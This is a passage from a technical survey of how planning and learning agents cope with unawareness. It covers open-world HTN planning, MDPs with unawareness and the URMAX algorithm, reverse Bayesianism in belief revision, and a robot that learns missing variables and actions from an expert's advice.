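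To handle an object it has never seen, the planner has to distinguish what is false from what it does not know. Off and Zhang store negative facts explicitly and leave everything else open by default. Suppose the robot knows of one mug, Bob's, but does not know its colour. Asked for a red mug, a closed-world program can answer only that it cannot derive one. The open-ended model returns two possibilities: Bob's mug may be red, or there may be another red mug that nobody has mentioned.

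This openness would produce an endless list of questions without some way to narrow it. Off (2013), in *Hierarchical Plan-based Robot Control in Open-Ended Environments*, sets three tests for a missing piece of information:

- It must be relevant, meaning that it would give the planner a new way to continue. Today's television schedule does not help a robot get into the kitchen.
- It must be possible. If Bob's mug is in the lab, the robot need not consider whether it is in the kitchen.
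- The robot must be able to acquire it. A robot that cannot tell open doors from shut ones gains nothing by wondering about them.

A designer can also restore the closed-world assumption for individual predicates. This makes sense for a building's layout, which rarely changes and which the designer can describe completely.

Off and Zhang, in *Continual HTN Planning and Acting in Open-Ended Domains*, then attach costs to the remaining questions. In their example, a robot in a lab has to get to the kitchen:

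| Route | What the robot must find out | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1, which it knows is open | Nothing | 100 |
| Door 2, which may be open or shut | Whether it is open | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| A door it does not know about | That such a door exists and is open | 100 + 50 + 300 = 450 |

The planner picks the lowest-cost route, which here is through door 1, and carries on planning. If door 1 were shut and opening it added more than 50 to the cost, the planner would choose door 2. It would then stop with a partial plan, and the robot would go and look at the door before planning the rest. Finding something out is itself a task and may raise further questions. To see where a mug is in the kitchen, the robot must first get into the room, which may require checking a door. The robot can also get information from a person. In one of Off and Zhang's examples, it asks Bob about a red mug other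 than his own.

These costs assume that the answer will be favourable. The 150 for door 2 does not include the chance that the door is shut, although Off's dissertation later describes how to add probabilities. By default, the robot also carries out all of its partial plan before it gathers the missing information, which is risky. Off and Zhang warn that a robot should usually avoid irreversible actions until it has a complete plan, but the designer has to write the rules that enforce this.

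Off and Zhang tested the system on TASER, a mobile robot that had to deliver Bob's mug to an office kitchen without knowing which doors were open. TASER succeeded in six rounds of planning and acting. It picked up the mug, found the first lab door shut and the second open, and later found the kitchen door open. Off and Zhang also ran simulations in five settings, each described by 88 to 2,050 facts. They randomly deleted 10% of the robot's facts, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, with 1,000 runs at each level except the last, which needed only one. The robot completed its task every time. The simulator held all the facts in the robot's own vocabulary and supplied the missing ones when the robot looked for them. These results show that the system can recover missing facts, but they don't test what happens when the robot's vocabulary lacks the terms for what is missing.

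### A new instance of an old kind

Off and Zhang's definitions make this limit exact. They describe the world with facts, concepts, rules about the domain and general rules of logic. An extension may add facts but must leave the other three parts unchanged, so the robot can discover another mug or another open door, but not a new property of mugs. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues assume that the knowledge base already contains the concept for whatever the person mentions. If someone asks for a defibrillator and there is no such concept, the program cannot link the new instance to anything. Their implementation must also be given all the locations in advance, and a designer has to write a template for each kind of task. A person also chooses the types and predicates in an open-world quantified goal beforehand.

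The planners also return to a fixed set of objects or predicates each time they plan. The rescue planner uses a fixed set of placeholders, and Jiang and colleagues' planner treats h1 as an ordinary object on its list. Off and Zhang's planner leaves some facts open, but they must all fit its existing predicates. The merged-states argument therefore still applies to any property without a predicate, such as whether an apple is contaminated.

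Adding a new instance can still protect a robot from a familiar kind of danger. Suppose the delivery robot's `move` operator requires that no crate stand in the way, and someone mentions a crate missing from the database. Adding that crate is enough to send the robot across the courtyard. A designer could also include a catch-all concept, `hazard`, which would work much like McCarthy's unnamed obstacles. But the robot would have to handle a hypothetical hazard differently from a hypothetical apple. It acts as if it will find the apple and gives up after a failed search, whereas it should stay away from a place where a hazard might be. A scan that detects nothing should not be enough to clear the corridor unless the sensor can detect that hazard.

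The same limit applies to actions. A robot can add a hypothetical medical kit to its list, but if the kit is in a locked cabinet and the planner has no action for unlocking cabinets, the robot cannot plan to get it out. In 2012, Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues addressed this problem in *Tell me when and why to do it!* by letting a person teach the planner a new action in words while the robot was running. By 2026, Xiao and colleagues had built a system that generated its own hypotheses about unmodelled action effects, new attributes and the locations of objects.

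## Learning to act when some actions are unknown

A robot that has no action for unlocking a cabinet might discover one by trial and error. Suppose the office building also has a service lift that would get the delivery robot to the lab faster than the corridor. If nobody mentions the lift, and the robot plans as if its list of actions were complete, it will keep using the corridor. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) consider an agent that knows it may be missing actions and can spend time looking for them, and they work out exactly when the search can succeed.

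### An action for finding actions

Halpern and colleagues add an explore action and a discovery function to an ordinary MDP. The agent can take the explore action in any state. It leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action the agent did not know about. The discovery function, D(j, t), is the probability that the t-th attempt reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered in that state and the previous t − 1 attempts all failed.

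D never falls as j rises, since it is no harder to find something when there is more to find. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone rules out part of the surface with each failure, so D rises. A mathematician searching for a proof has more reason to doubt that one exists after each failure, so D falls. If an agent tests random candidates from a fixed space of movements, D stays constant.

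Missing states cause less trouble in this model, because an agent can reach a new state by taking an action it already knows and then add the state to its list. This works only if the agent can tell the new state from the old ones. The delivery robot can't tell the gas-filled corridor from the clean one, so these results apply to the lift example but not to the gas example.

### The condition on the discovery rate

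Suppose the lift is the only undiscovered action. The chance that the robot has still not found it after t attempts is

```
(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,t))
```

Because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the discovery probabilities so far. If S grows without limit, the chance of missing the lift approaches zero. If S stays below some finite number and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the chance of missing the lift stays above a fixed positive number.

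Halpern and colleagues give D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)² as an example of a rate that is too low. Successive attempts then succeed with probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on. A rate of 1/(t + 1), which declines slightly more slowly, is high enough.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Sum of the chances | Still undiscovered after 99 attempts | After 999 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | Never exceeds 0.645 | 50.5% | 50.05% |
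| 1/(t + 1) | Grows without limit, like ln t | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/100 every time | Grows without limit, like t/100 | 37% | 0.004% |

At the rate 1/(t + 1)², nearly all of the robot's chance of success lies in the first few attempts. After ten failures, it has only a one-in-twelve chance of finding the lift, even if it searches forever.

The general theorem is that an agent can learn to act near-optimally if and only if the sum of D(1, t) over all t is infinite. "Near-optimally" means that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent's long-run average reward comes as close as the designer likes to that of the best policy using every action, including those the agent did not know at the start. The condition uses j = 1 because the last missing action is the hardest to find. When the sum is finite, knowing how many actions are missing or how much reward they would bring doesn't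 help the agent, just as a mathematician may know exactly how valuable a proof would be and still never find it.

How long learning takes depends on how fast the sum grows. The agent can learn in polynomial time if and only if the sum over the first T attempts grows at least as fast as some multiple of ln T. The rate 1/(t + 1) just meets this requirement. If the sum grows only like ln(ln T), the agent will still find the action eventually, but the chance of missing it falls roughly like 1/ln T, so reducing that chance to 1% would take about e^100 attempts, or more than 10^43.

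### How the algorithm decides when to stop looking

Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, extends an earlier one called RMAX, which learns the effects of a known list of actions. RMAX assigns the highest possible reward to any action the agent has not tried often enough, so the agent tries it. After enough trials, the algorithm uses the observed results instead. URMAX treats exploring for unknown actions the same way. Once the agent has explored a state K₀ times without success, the algorithm sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent never explores that state again.

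K₀ is the smallest number of attempts for which the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 10 states and δ = 0.05, the sum must reach about 6.68. If the chance of discovery is always 1%, this takes 669 attempts per state. If the chance is 1/(t + 1) on attempt t, it takes about 1,220. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², the sum never exceeds 0.645, so no number of attempts is enough.

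URMAX works without being given the number of states or actions in advance. It starts with small guesses, raises them step by step and learns a new policy each time. It never stops, because the agent cannot determine when its guesses are large enough.

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can still take very long. URMAX also requires a minimum number of trials before it treats the effects of an action in a state as known. With 10 states, a policy that needs 10 steps to show its value, and a tolerance of one tenth of the maximum reward, that minimum is about 64 billion trials. This is a worst-case bound, and a real robot might need far fewer.

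The guarantee also offers little protection against accidents. It concerns long-run average reward, so a damaging early trial doesn't affect it, and URMAX's optimism leads the agent to try every action it finds. In the model, exploring can reduce the agent's reward but never changes the state. But a real robot that explores by pressing unfamiliar buttons might set off the sprinklers. Halpern and colleagues conclude that when discovery would take exponential time, human engineers have to design the actions, because the robot cannot be relied on to find them.

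### A simulated robot finds its own steps

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, used URMAX to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk. The robot had 20 joints and had to get from the centre of a circular arena to the edge, five metres away. An action was a sequence of four body positions that lasted about half a second. With three settings for each of six leg and ankle joints, there are (3⁶)⁴ such sequences, or about 282 billion, and most make the robot fall over. Rong and colleagues counted an action as useful if it moved the robot without a fall, and treated the robot as unaware of the useful actions it had not yet found.

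They ran each of three searches once, for 24 hours. Two tested random candidates. The third used hints that a human expert gave before the trial: a rough order of leg movements resembling a human walk, a ready-made action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested finer settings for the ankles, which greatly increased the number of candidates.

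| Search | Candidate actions | Useful actions found | Best average progress per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two settings per joint | 16.8 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| Random, three settings per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| Expert hints, finer ankle settings | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The best gait moved the robot backwards, more than ten times as fast as the only stable gait that a simpler program found by repeating one useful action. With a program that tried random sequences, the robot went no further than 34 centimetres before it fell.

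With a single trial of each kind, some of the differences could be due to chance, and the trial with hints also used different ankle settings. But the differences are in the direction the theory predicts. Rong and colleagues represent a teacher as a guarantee that D(1, t) never drops below some fixed positive number, however many attempts have failed. They prove that learning time then depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of candidates. With bad hints, though, the robot did worse than with random search.

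The robot was unaware of its future gaits only in a weak sense. People had already listed its joints, chosen the possible settings and defined what counts as a fall, so every gait was in the search space. Random search of a finite space has a constant chance of success, which always satisfies the condition. By contrast, if the service lift opens only with a staff card that the delivery robot does not have, no arm movement will open it, and D(1, t) is zero on every attempt until a person gives the robot a card.

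### Keeping the old odds

When URMAX discovers an action, it keeps its estimates for the old ones and starts learning about the new one from scratch. But a new possibility can also affect what an agent should believe about the current situation. Suppose the robot has stalled in the corridor, and its model gives a probability of 0.6 that door d2 is shut and 0.4 that the motor has failed. A technician then points out that a cable on the floor may have caught the wheels. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the combined probability of the two old explanations has to fall to make room for the new one.

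Bayes' rule cannot make room for a possibility that was not in the model. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities:

```
new P(A) / new P(B)  =  old P(A) / old P(B)
```

If the cable gets a probability of 0.1, the other explanations share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions as before. The shut door gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the motor gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so their ratio stays at 1.5. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If the robot later rules out the cable, ordinary updating returns the door to 0.54/0.9 = 0.6 and the motor to 0.36/0.9 = 0.4.

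Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. For example, a bet that pays 2 units if the door is shut is initially worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and a bet that pays 3 units if the motor has failed is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent is indifferent between them. The agent then discovers that the cable could also be the cause, in which case neither bet pays. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery should not change the agent's preference between two options that have the same result in the new case. The agent must therefore still be indifferent, so 2 × P(door) = 3 × P(motor), and the ratio of P(door) to P(motor) stays at 1.5.

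They treat new outcomes and new actions differently. In their framework, a state specifies what every available action would lead to, so two actions with two possible outcomes each give four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five more states, and the probabilities of the original four shrink in proportion. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the four states in two, and the probabilities of each pair must add up to that of the state it replaces. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call these two kinds of growth expansion and refinement. Adding the gas is a refinement, because the predicate `gas(p)` splits old model states in two. If the robot assigned a probability of 0.8 to "d2 is open", the probabilities of the versions with and without gas would add up to 0.8.

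The rule also appears well outside its original setting. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) mentions it in connection with an agent that learns of new variables from an expert. Economists still assume it, as in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025).

### When the newcomer takes sides

Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for the restricted cases its defenders had in mind, but deny that rationality requires it in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late that evening. You conclude that the two are probably having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. Suppose you had given a probability of 0.6 to an affair and 0.4 to an ordinary friendship. A party would explain the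 visit without an affair, so you might now reasonably give 0.3 to an affair and 0.7 to friendship, with or without a party. The ratio of the first probability to the second has fallen from 1.5 to about 0.43.

Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose a filmgoer does not know whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy and gives each a probability of 0.5. The filmgoer then realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so easy language seems likely, say 0.8. If 70% of films in easy language are thrillers, but only 20% of those in difficult language are, the probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The odds have moved from 1:1 to 3:2 because the filmgoer divided up the possibilities in a new way, without receiving any new information about the programme.

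A defender could reply that the filmgoer already knew about the owner's tastes and is merely correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer could not have made the inference before thinking of language difficulty. A defender could also argue that "they are having an affair" becomes a different proposition once a party is possible, so no old odds have really changed. This saves the rule but makes it nearly empty, since almost any change in belief could then count as a change of proposition.

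A more promising reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility without changing the odds among the old ones, and then learns something in the ordinary way. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a formal version of this idea, in which an agent can follow reverse Bayesianism and still end up with different odds, because the beliefs an observer sees also reflect conventional updating. Steele and Stefánsson object that in their examples nothing would prompt the learning in the second step. That objection is strong for the filmgoer, who merely has a thought, but weaker for a robot that gets its concepts from people. A technician who mentions a cable gives the robot some evidence as well as a new possibility, because people usually have a reason for mentioning a cable.

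Steele and Stefánsson suggest keeping the rule for cases where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows how hard it is to turn this into a formal test. In one of her examples, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give 0.5 to each of them. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the newcomer gets 0.1 in each case, sensible results would be:

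| | Old possibilities | Before | After | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord, Bob | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45 | Other tenant, 0.1 |
| Coin | Heads, lion | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4 | Stonehenge, 0.1 |

Learning about the other tenant lowers the probability of both suspects. Learning about the Stonehenge design lowers only the probability of the lion, because a new design on the tails side does not make a fair coin land tails more often. Yet the two cases have the same logical structure. Before the discovery, "tails" and "lion" were equivalent, as were "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing". No rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities can give both answers.

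A planner's result can therefore depend on which symbols its designer chose. If its old states are "heads" and "lion", and it adds "Stonehenge" as a third, reverse Bayesianism lowers the probability of heads to 0.45. But the probability correctly stays at 0.5 if the old states are "heads" and "tails" and the planner splits tails in two.

Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. You would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant on your first visit to Bob's flat, but astonished if you had stayed there many times. These dispositions existed before you thought of another tenant, and they help determine how your beliefs should change. The explanation is plausible for people, but it doesn't help the delivery robot, whose model contains nothing about cables or gas until someone adds them.

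Other replies change the procedure. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that an agent must work out how its set of possibilities has changed before it assigns probabilities. In the coin case, the agent would establish that Stonehenge is a kind of tails before applying any rule about odds. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its probabilities and holds several alternative sets in reserve. The agent updates every set by reverse Bayesianism, but the discovery may make a different set the most credible. If the agent switches to that set, an observer will see the old odds change.

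### How much probability to give the newcomer

In the corridor example, the figure of 0.1 for the cable was an assumption. Reverse Bayesianism equally allows 0.001 or 0.5, as long as the ratio between the probabilities of the door and the motor stays the same. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the range of permissible beliefs.

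In Halpern and colleagues' theory, the designer has to provide the function D, which gives the chance of finding an action if there is one to find. D does not give the probability that an undiscovered action exists, or that a newly discovered one will be useful.

A planner can prepare for possibilities it doesn't know about by reserving some probability for "none of the above". Karni and Vierø (2014) do this for the outcomes of actions in *Awareness of Unawareness*. They compare an old medicine, which has shown no side effects over years of use, with a new one that seems more effective but might have effects nobody has imagined. The unknown outcome can have a higher probability under the new medicine, and its value reflects how much the patient fears or welcomes surprises. A designer could use the same method to make a robot more cautious about one route than another, even without a concept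 for what might be wrong there.

After a discovery, the reserve may shrink, grow or stay the same. As explorers mapped each region, less of the Earth remained unknown, but discovering the structure of DNA showed biologists how much they still had to learn. Karni and Vierø infer the size of the reserve from a person's choices, so their theory describes how much ignorance the person allows for, but not how much they should. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "none of the above", because defining it seems to require a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the known ones. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends such catch-alls and argues that, with them, all growth in awareness can be treated as refinement within ordinary Bayesian theory.

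For a delivery robot without a gas sensor, the courtyard is the better route only if gas is present on more than 0.5% of trips. Once the technician has added `gas(p)` to the vocabulary, reverse Bayesianism keeps the probability that d2 is open at 0.8, but it allows the probability of gas to be 0.1% or 10%. To choose a route, the robot therefore also needs an estimate of that probability, either from the technician or from a record of past leaks.

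## The coffee robot: an expert reveals missing variables and actions

Reverse Bayesianism applies only once an agent has a new concept. Innes and Lascarides, two computer scientists at the University of Edinburgh, designed a procedure that also covers the earlier steps. Their robot detects that its vocabulary is too small, gets the missing term from an expert and adds it to the model it has already learned. The agent in Halpern and colleagues' theory of MDPs with unawareness finds unknown actions by exploring, whereas the robot learns of them from the expert, who also names unknown state variables (parts of a state description, such as whether it is raining).

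### Thirty-two situations that look the same

In the smaller of the two test problems, a robot has to buy coffee at a café and bring it to its owner. If it goes out in the rain without an umbrella, it gets wet. Six yes-or-no variables and four actions describe the problem completely, but the robot starts with one of each:

| | True problem | Robot's starting vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | User has coffee, robot has coffee, raining, robot is wet, location, robot has umbrella | User has coffee |
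| Actions | Move, buy coffee, deliver coffee, get umbrella | Move |

Six yes-or-no variables give 2⁶ = 64 states, and four actions bring the total to 256 state-action pairs. An episode ends when the user has coffee, so the robot still has work to do in the 32 states where the user has none. It cannot tell these 32 states apart, and its only available action in each is to move.

The robot tries to maximise its discounted reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, so a reward of 1 that is four steps away counts as 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The policy error is the expected difference in discounted reward between the best policy and the robot's policy. The robot chooses what it considers the best action 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

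An expert watches the robot at work. In the experiments this is a program that knows the true problem and can compute the value of every action in every state, although it does not know what the robot believes. Innes and Lascarides wanted the two to interact like a teacher and an apprentice, so the expert mostly lets the robot learn by itself. It volunteers advice only when three conditions hold:

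- More than 10 steps have passed since its last advice.
- The robot's error since then is above a tolerance, β, which is normally 0.1, or the current episode has lasted more than 50 steps.
- Another action would have been better than the one the robot just took.

### Advice that names an unknown action

The 50-step limit matters at the start, because a robot that can only move will go back and forth forever without finishing an episode. Suppose that on a dry day the robot leaves the office for the café at step 51. This is the right action, so the expert stays silent. At step 52 the robot leaves the café without coffee. The expert then tells it that, in the last step, buying coffee would have been better than moving.

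The robot adds a new action, "buy coffee", to its list. It has never performed this action, so none of its past data are relevant to it. The robot can therefore start a new model of what buying coffee does without changing the rest of its knowledge.

The expert's phrase "in the last step" is deliberately ambiguous. An exact statement would describe the whole state: the robot is at the café, it has no coffee, it is dry, it has no umbrella, and it is not raining. That would introduce five unknown variables at once, and a larger problem could involve dozens. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work for one-off decisions, limits each message to one new term, partly to keep the computation manageable. There are 25 possible diagrams of what causes what for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281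 for five, so an agent that received several new terms at once would have too many ways to connect them.

The expert could instead restrict the statement to words the robot knows: "When the user has no coffee, buying is better than moving." But this is false when the robot is in the office, and the expert is supposed to be truthful. Referring to "the last step" avoids both problems. The expert means the full state, while the robot can only interpret the phrase in its own vocabulary. It draws two conclusions:

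It is certain that a "buy coffee" action exists and that it is better than moving in at least one state where the user has no coffee.

default:  In every state where the user has no coffee,
          buying coffee is better than moving.
```

The certain conclusion stays true whatever the robot learns later, but the default conclusion is an assumption that the robot may have to withdraw, much like McCarthy's assumption that a boat is usable. Until then, the robot can follow the default conclusion even where its own data support a different one.

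### Two pieces of advice that conflict

After step 52 the robot is in the office, where the default conclusion leads it to try to buy coffee. Suppose it is still trying at step 63, the earliest step at which the expert may speak again. The expert tells it that moving would have been better than buying.

| Step | What the robot records | Where it is | What it does | What the expert recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
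| 52 | User has no coffee | Café | Moves | Buying coffee |
| 63 | User has no coffee | Office | Tries to buy coffee | Moving |

The expert has said that buying is better than moving, and also that moving is better than buying, in two states that the robot describes identically. Since the expert never errs, the states must have differed in a way the robot cannot express. The robot asks which variable had different values at steps 52 and 63, and the expert answers "location".

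The robot adds location to its variables and can now learn to buy coffee when it is at the café and move when it is in the office. It withdraws both default conclusions but keeps the certain ones, that there is a state in which buying is better and another in which moving is better.

In the merged-states argument, only someone with a richer vocabulary could tell two merged states apart. With conflicting advice, the robot can discover for itself that it has merged two states, even before it has a variable that distinguishes them.

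The expert's answer can be incomplete. If it had also started to rain between the two steps, the expert could have truthfully answered "whether it is raining". The robot would then have added rain but still been unable to tell the café from the office. But the same conflict could arise again on two dry days, when rain could not be the answer. Innes and Lascarides prove that, once the robot knows every action the best policy needs, as long as it treats two states that call for different actions as the same, either the expert eventually names another variable or the robot's error settles at or below the expert's tolerance.

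A robot could also respond to a conflict by inventing a variable, say `x1`, to stand for whatever was different. Innes and colleagues reject this because the robot might later have to retract `x1`, or work out whether it was the same as a variable it heard about afterwards. Their robot instead always asks the expert, so its vocabulary contains only terms from the true problem, but it cannot make progress on a conflict without the expert.

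In the 2018 version, once the agent learns a new variable of this kind, it also stops comparing new advice with earlier advice. It never recorded the variable's earlier values, so it can no longer tell whether the old and new advice concern the same state.

### A reward that no known variable explains

The robot can also find a gap from its rewards, without advice. The larger test problem, Factory, comes from *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 2013), a paper on solving large MDPs. In a small version, an agent has to connect two objects. It gets a reward of 10 if they are connected and painted, 5 if connected but unpainted, and nothing otherwise.

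Suppose an agent knows only the variable "connected". It connects two objects and gets a reward of 10, then connects two more and gets 5. "Connected" alone can't explain both rewards, so the agent must be missing a variable. It asks the expert what else affects the reward, and the expert answers "painted". In the same way, the coffee robot could find out that getting wet matters.

The agent may already know the variable without realising that it affects the reward. But if two states agree on every variable the agent knows and their rewards still differ, it must be missing a variable. In the 2018 paper's farming example, an agent that grows barley knows that yield and protein content affect its reward. If those variables can't explain the rewards it receives, it asks the expert what else matters, and the answer might be bad publicity.

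This inference is valid only if the same state always gives the same reward, which Innes and Lascarides assume. It would work for the gas leak, because the delivery robot would record one trip through the corridor with 0 units of harm and another with 1,000. But suppose the robot's reward also depended on its battery use, which varied slightly for no reason the robot could record. Trips with penalties of 3.0 and 3.1 units would then count as proof of a missing variable, and the robot would keep asking the expert about differences that don't matter. A practical version would need a statistical test for whether a difference is too large to be noise.

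### Fitting a new variable into the old model

For each action, the robot learns which variables influence which others. Hoey and colleagues' factory agent, for example, has an action for bolting two objects together. Whether the objects end up connected depends on seven variables, such as whether they are drilled, but not on whether they are painted. A variable's parents are the variables that directly influence it, and the robot keeps a probability for each possible set of parents.

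Suppose the coffee robot is learning what determines whether the user has coffee after the action "deliver coffee". It knows about location but doesn't yet have a variable for whether it is carrying coffee. From its past attempts, it gives a probability of 0.7 to location being the only parent and 0.3 to there being no parents at all. Then the expert reveals the variable "robot has coffee". Call the new variable Z. Each old parent set S now has two versions, one without Z and one with it, and the robot divides the old probability between them:

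```
new P(S)        =  (1 − ρ) × old P(S)
new P(S and Z)  =     ρ    × old P(S)
```

The share ρ is a number below 0.5 that the designer chooses. In the experiments it was 0.1, which gives these results:

| Parents of "user has coffee" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Location and "robot has coffee" | – | 0.07 |
| "Robot has coffee" | – | 0.03 |

The probabilities of the two old sets are still in the ratio 7 to 3, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and the probabilities of the two versions of each set add up to its old probability. The low value of ρ reflects a preference for simple models, in which most variables do not affect each other.

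A delivery depends on both location and having coffee. This correct set of parents starts with a probability of only 0.07, while location alone is nine times as probable. If the outcome of each further attempt is twice as probable under the correct set as under location alone, the correct set will overtake after four attempts, since 2⁴ = 16 is greater than 9.

A robot that started again from nothing would need more evidence to find the correct pair of parents. With three variables and ρ = 0.1, the default probability is 0.9³ = 0.729 for no parents and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 for the correct pair, so the odds against the correct pair are 81 to 1. The robot that keeps its results faces odds of about 4 to 1 in the same comparison, because it has already learned that location matters.

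The robot has no information yet about what influences the new variable, so it uses the default probabilities for that variable. It also leaves its estimate of each state's value unchanged, in effect assuming that the new variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

### Why the robot cannot rescore its past data

The robot can't judge whether Z is a parent by checking how well Z explains the old trials, because it never recorded Z. Innes and Lascarides consider two ways around this problem and reject both.

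One option is to treat the old values of Z as missing data and estimate them. Standard methods for this would require repeated passes through the robot's whole history and make it hard to keep the learned model compact.

The other is to judge each parent set on all the data available for it, which means the whole history for sets without Z but only the new trials for sets with Z. The scores then can't be compared, because each one multiplies the probabilities that a model gave to the observed outcomes, so every additional trial tends to lower it. Suppose a good model without Z gave a probability of 0.9 to each of 200 outcomes. Its score is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 0.0000000007. A useless model that includes Z and guesses with probability 0.5 on each of 10 new trials scores 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The useless model's score is more than a million times higher because it was tested on fewer trials.

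The robot discards its old counts but summarizes what they implied as a set of imaginary observations. The designer chooses the size of this set with a parameter, K, which was 5 in the experiments.

For example, suppose the robot knows that it can get wet but doesn't know about rain. It has set out dry 200 times and ended up wet on 80 of them, or 40%. Then it learns about rain. With K = 5, the 200 trials shrink to five imaginary ones, two wet and three dry. The robot has no record of which trials took place in the rain, so it assigns half of each number to rain and half to dry weather. Its estimate is therefore still 40% in both kinds of weather. It then makes ten trips in the rain and gets wet every time, and ten in dry weather and stays dry every time. Its new estimates depend on K:

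| | K = 5 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting wet in the rain | (1 + 10) / (2.5 + 10) = 88% | (20 + 10) / (50 + 10) = 50% |
| Chance of getting wet in dry weather | 1 / (2.5 + 10) = 8% | 20 / (50 + 10) = 33% |

A high K makes the robot slow to accept that rain matters. Lowering K lets it adapt faster, but it then makes less use of what it already knew, which is a drawback if the new variable turns out to be irrelevant to the relationship in question. Innes and Lascarides report no experiments with other values of K, so it is unclear how much the choice matters in practice.

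### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Innes and Lascarides prove that the robot's average error eventually settles at a value no higher than β, however small its starting vocabulary. The theorem and the setting in which they prove it involve several assumptions:

- The expert knows the true problem completely, is cooperative and never makes a mistake.
- The expert and the robot share a formal language that someone has specified in advance, so the robot never misparses a sentence.
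- The robot's starting vocabulary is incomplete but contains nothing false.
- Once the expert has named a variable, the robot can observe its value from then on.
- Rewards depend only on the current state, without any randomness, and the reward function never changes.
- The best policy always brings an episode to an end.
- Every variable is relevant to the best policy. This means that for each variable there are two states that differ only in that variable and call for different actions. Whether the robot is already wet could meet this condition, since a dry robot may need an umbrella in the rain, while for a wet one it is too late.

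Innes and Lascarides changed two of their test problems to fit the assumption that episodes end. They lowered the discount factor in the coffee problem from 0.9 to 0.8, and in Factory they added a reward of 0.01 for some outcomes that originally earned nothing, so that the best policy would finish each episode.

The assumption that the robot can observe any variable it has heard of removes much of the practical difficulty. Innes and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how an agent learns to recognise what a new word refers to. The assumption may be reasonable for location, since most robots have some way to work out where they are. But if the technician tells the delivery robot about gas, the robot still has no gas sensor, so with the word alone it can at most avoid the corridor on every trip.

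The bound depends on the expert's patience and does not shrink to zero with more experience. Once the robot performs well enough for the expert, the expert has no reason to say more. A robot with a tolerant expert may therefore never learn about some variables and actions, even though the theorem holds.

### Coffee, widgets and a tolerant expert

In the coffee problem, Innes and Lascarides let the robot act for 1,000 steps and averaged the results of 50 runs. The robot started with one variable and one action, but quickly learned the others it needed and converged on the best policy. They compared this robot with one that started with the true model, one that acted at random, and one that discarded its learned model and value estimates at every discovery. The robot that discarded what it had learned also reached the best policy, but took longer.

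Factory is much larger, with 14 variables and 14 actions, which give 774,144 state-action pairs. An agent has to shape, paint and connect two widgets, and it earns more if the product matches the quality customers demand. Bolting the widgets together makes a high-quality product, while gluing them makes a cheap one. The agent starts with one variable, "connected", and four actions: bolt, glue and two kinds of drilling, so at first it treats the task as simply connecting the widgets.

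Each run lasted 10,000 steps, so the agent could try at most 1.3% of the pairs. It still converged on the best behaviour over 20 runs, again faster than the agent that restarted. It could generalise from so little experience because it had learned which variables affect which. For example, what it learned about bolting unpainted widgets also applied to painted ones.

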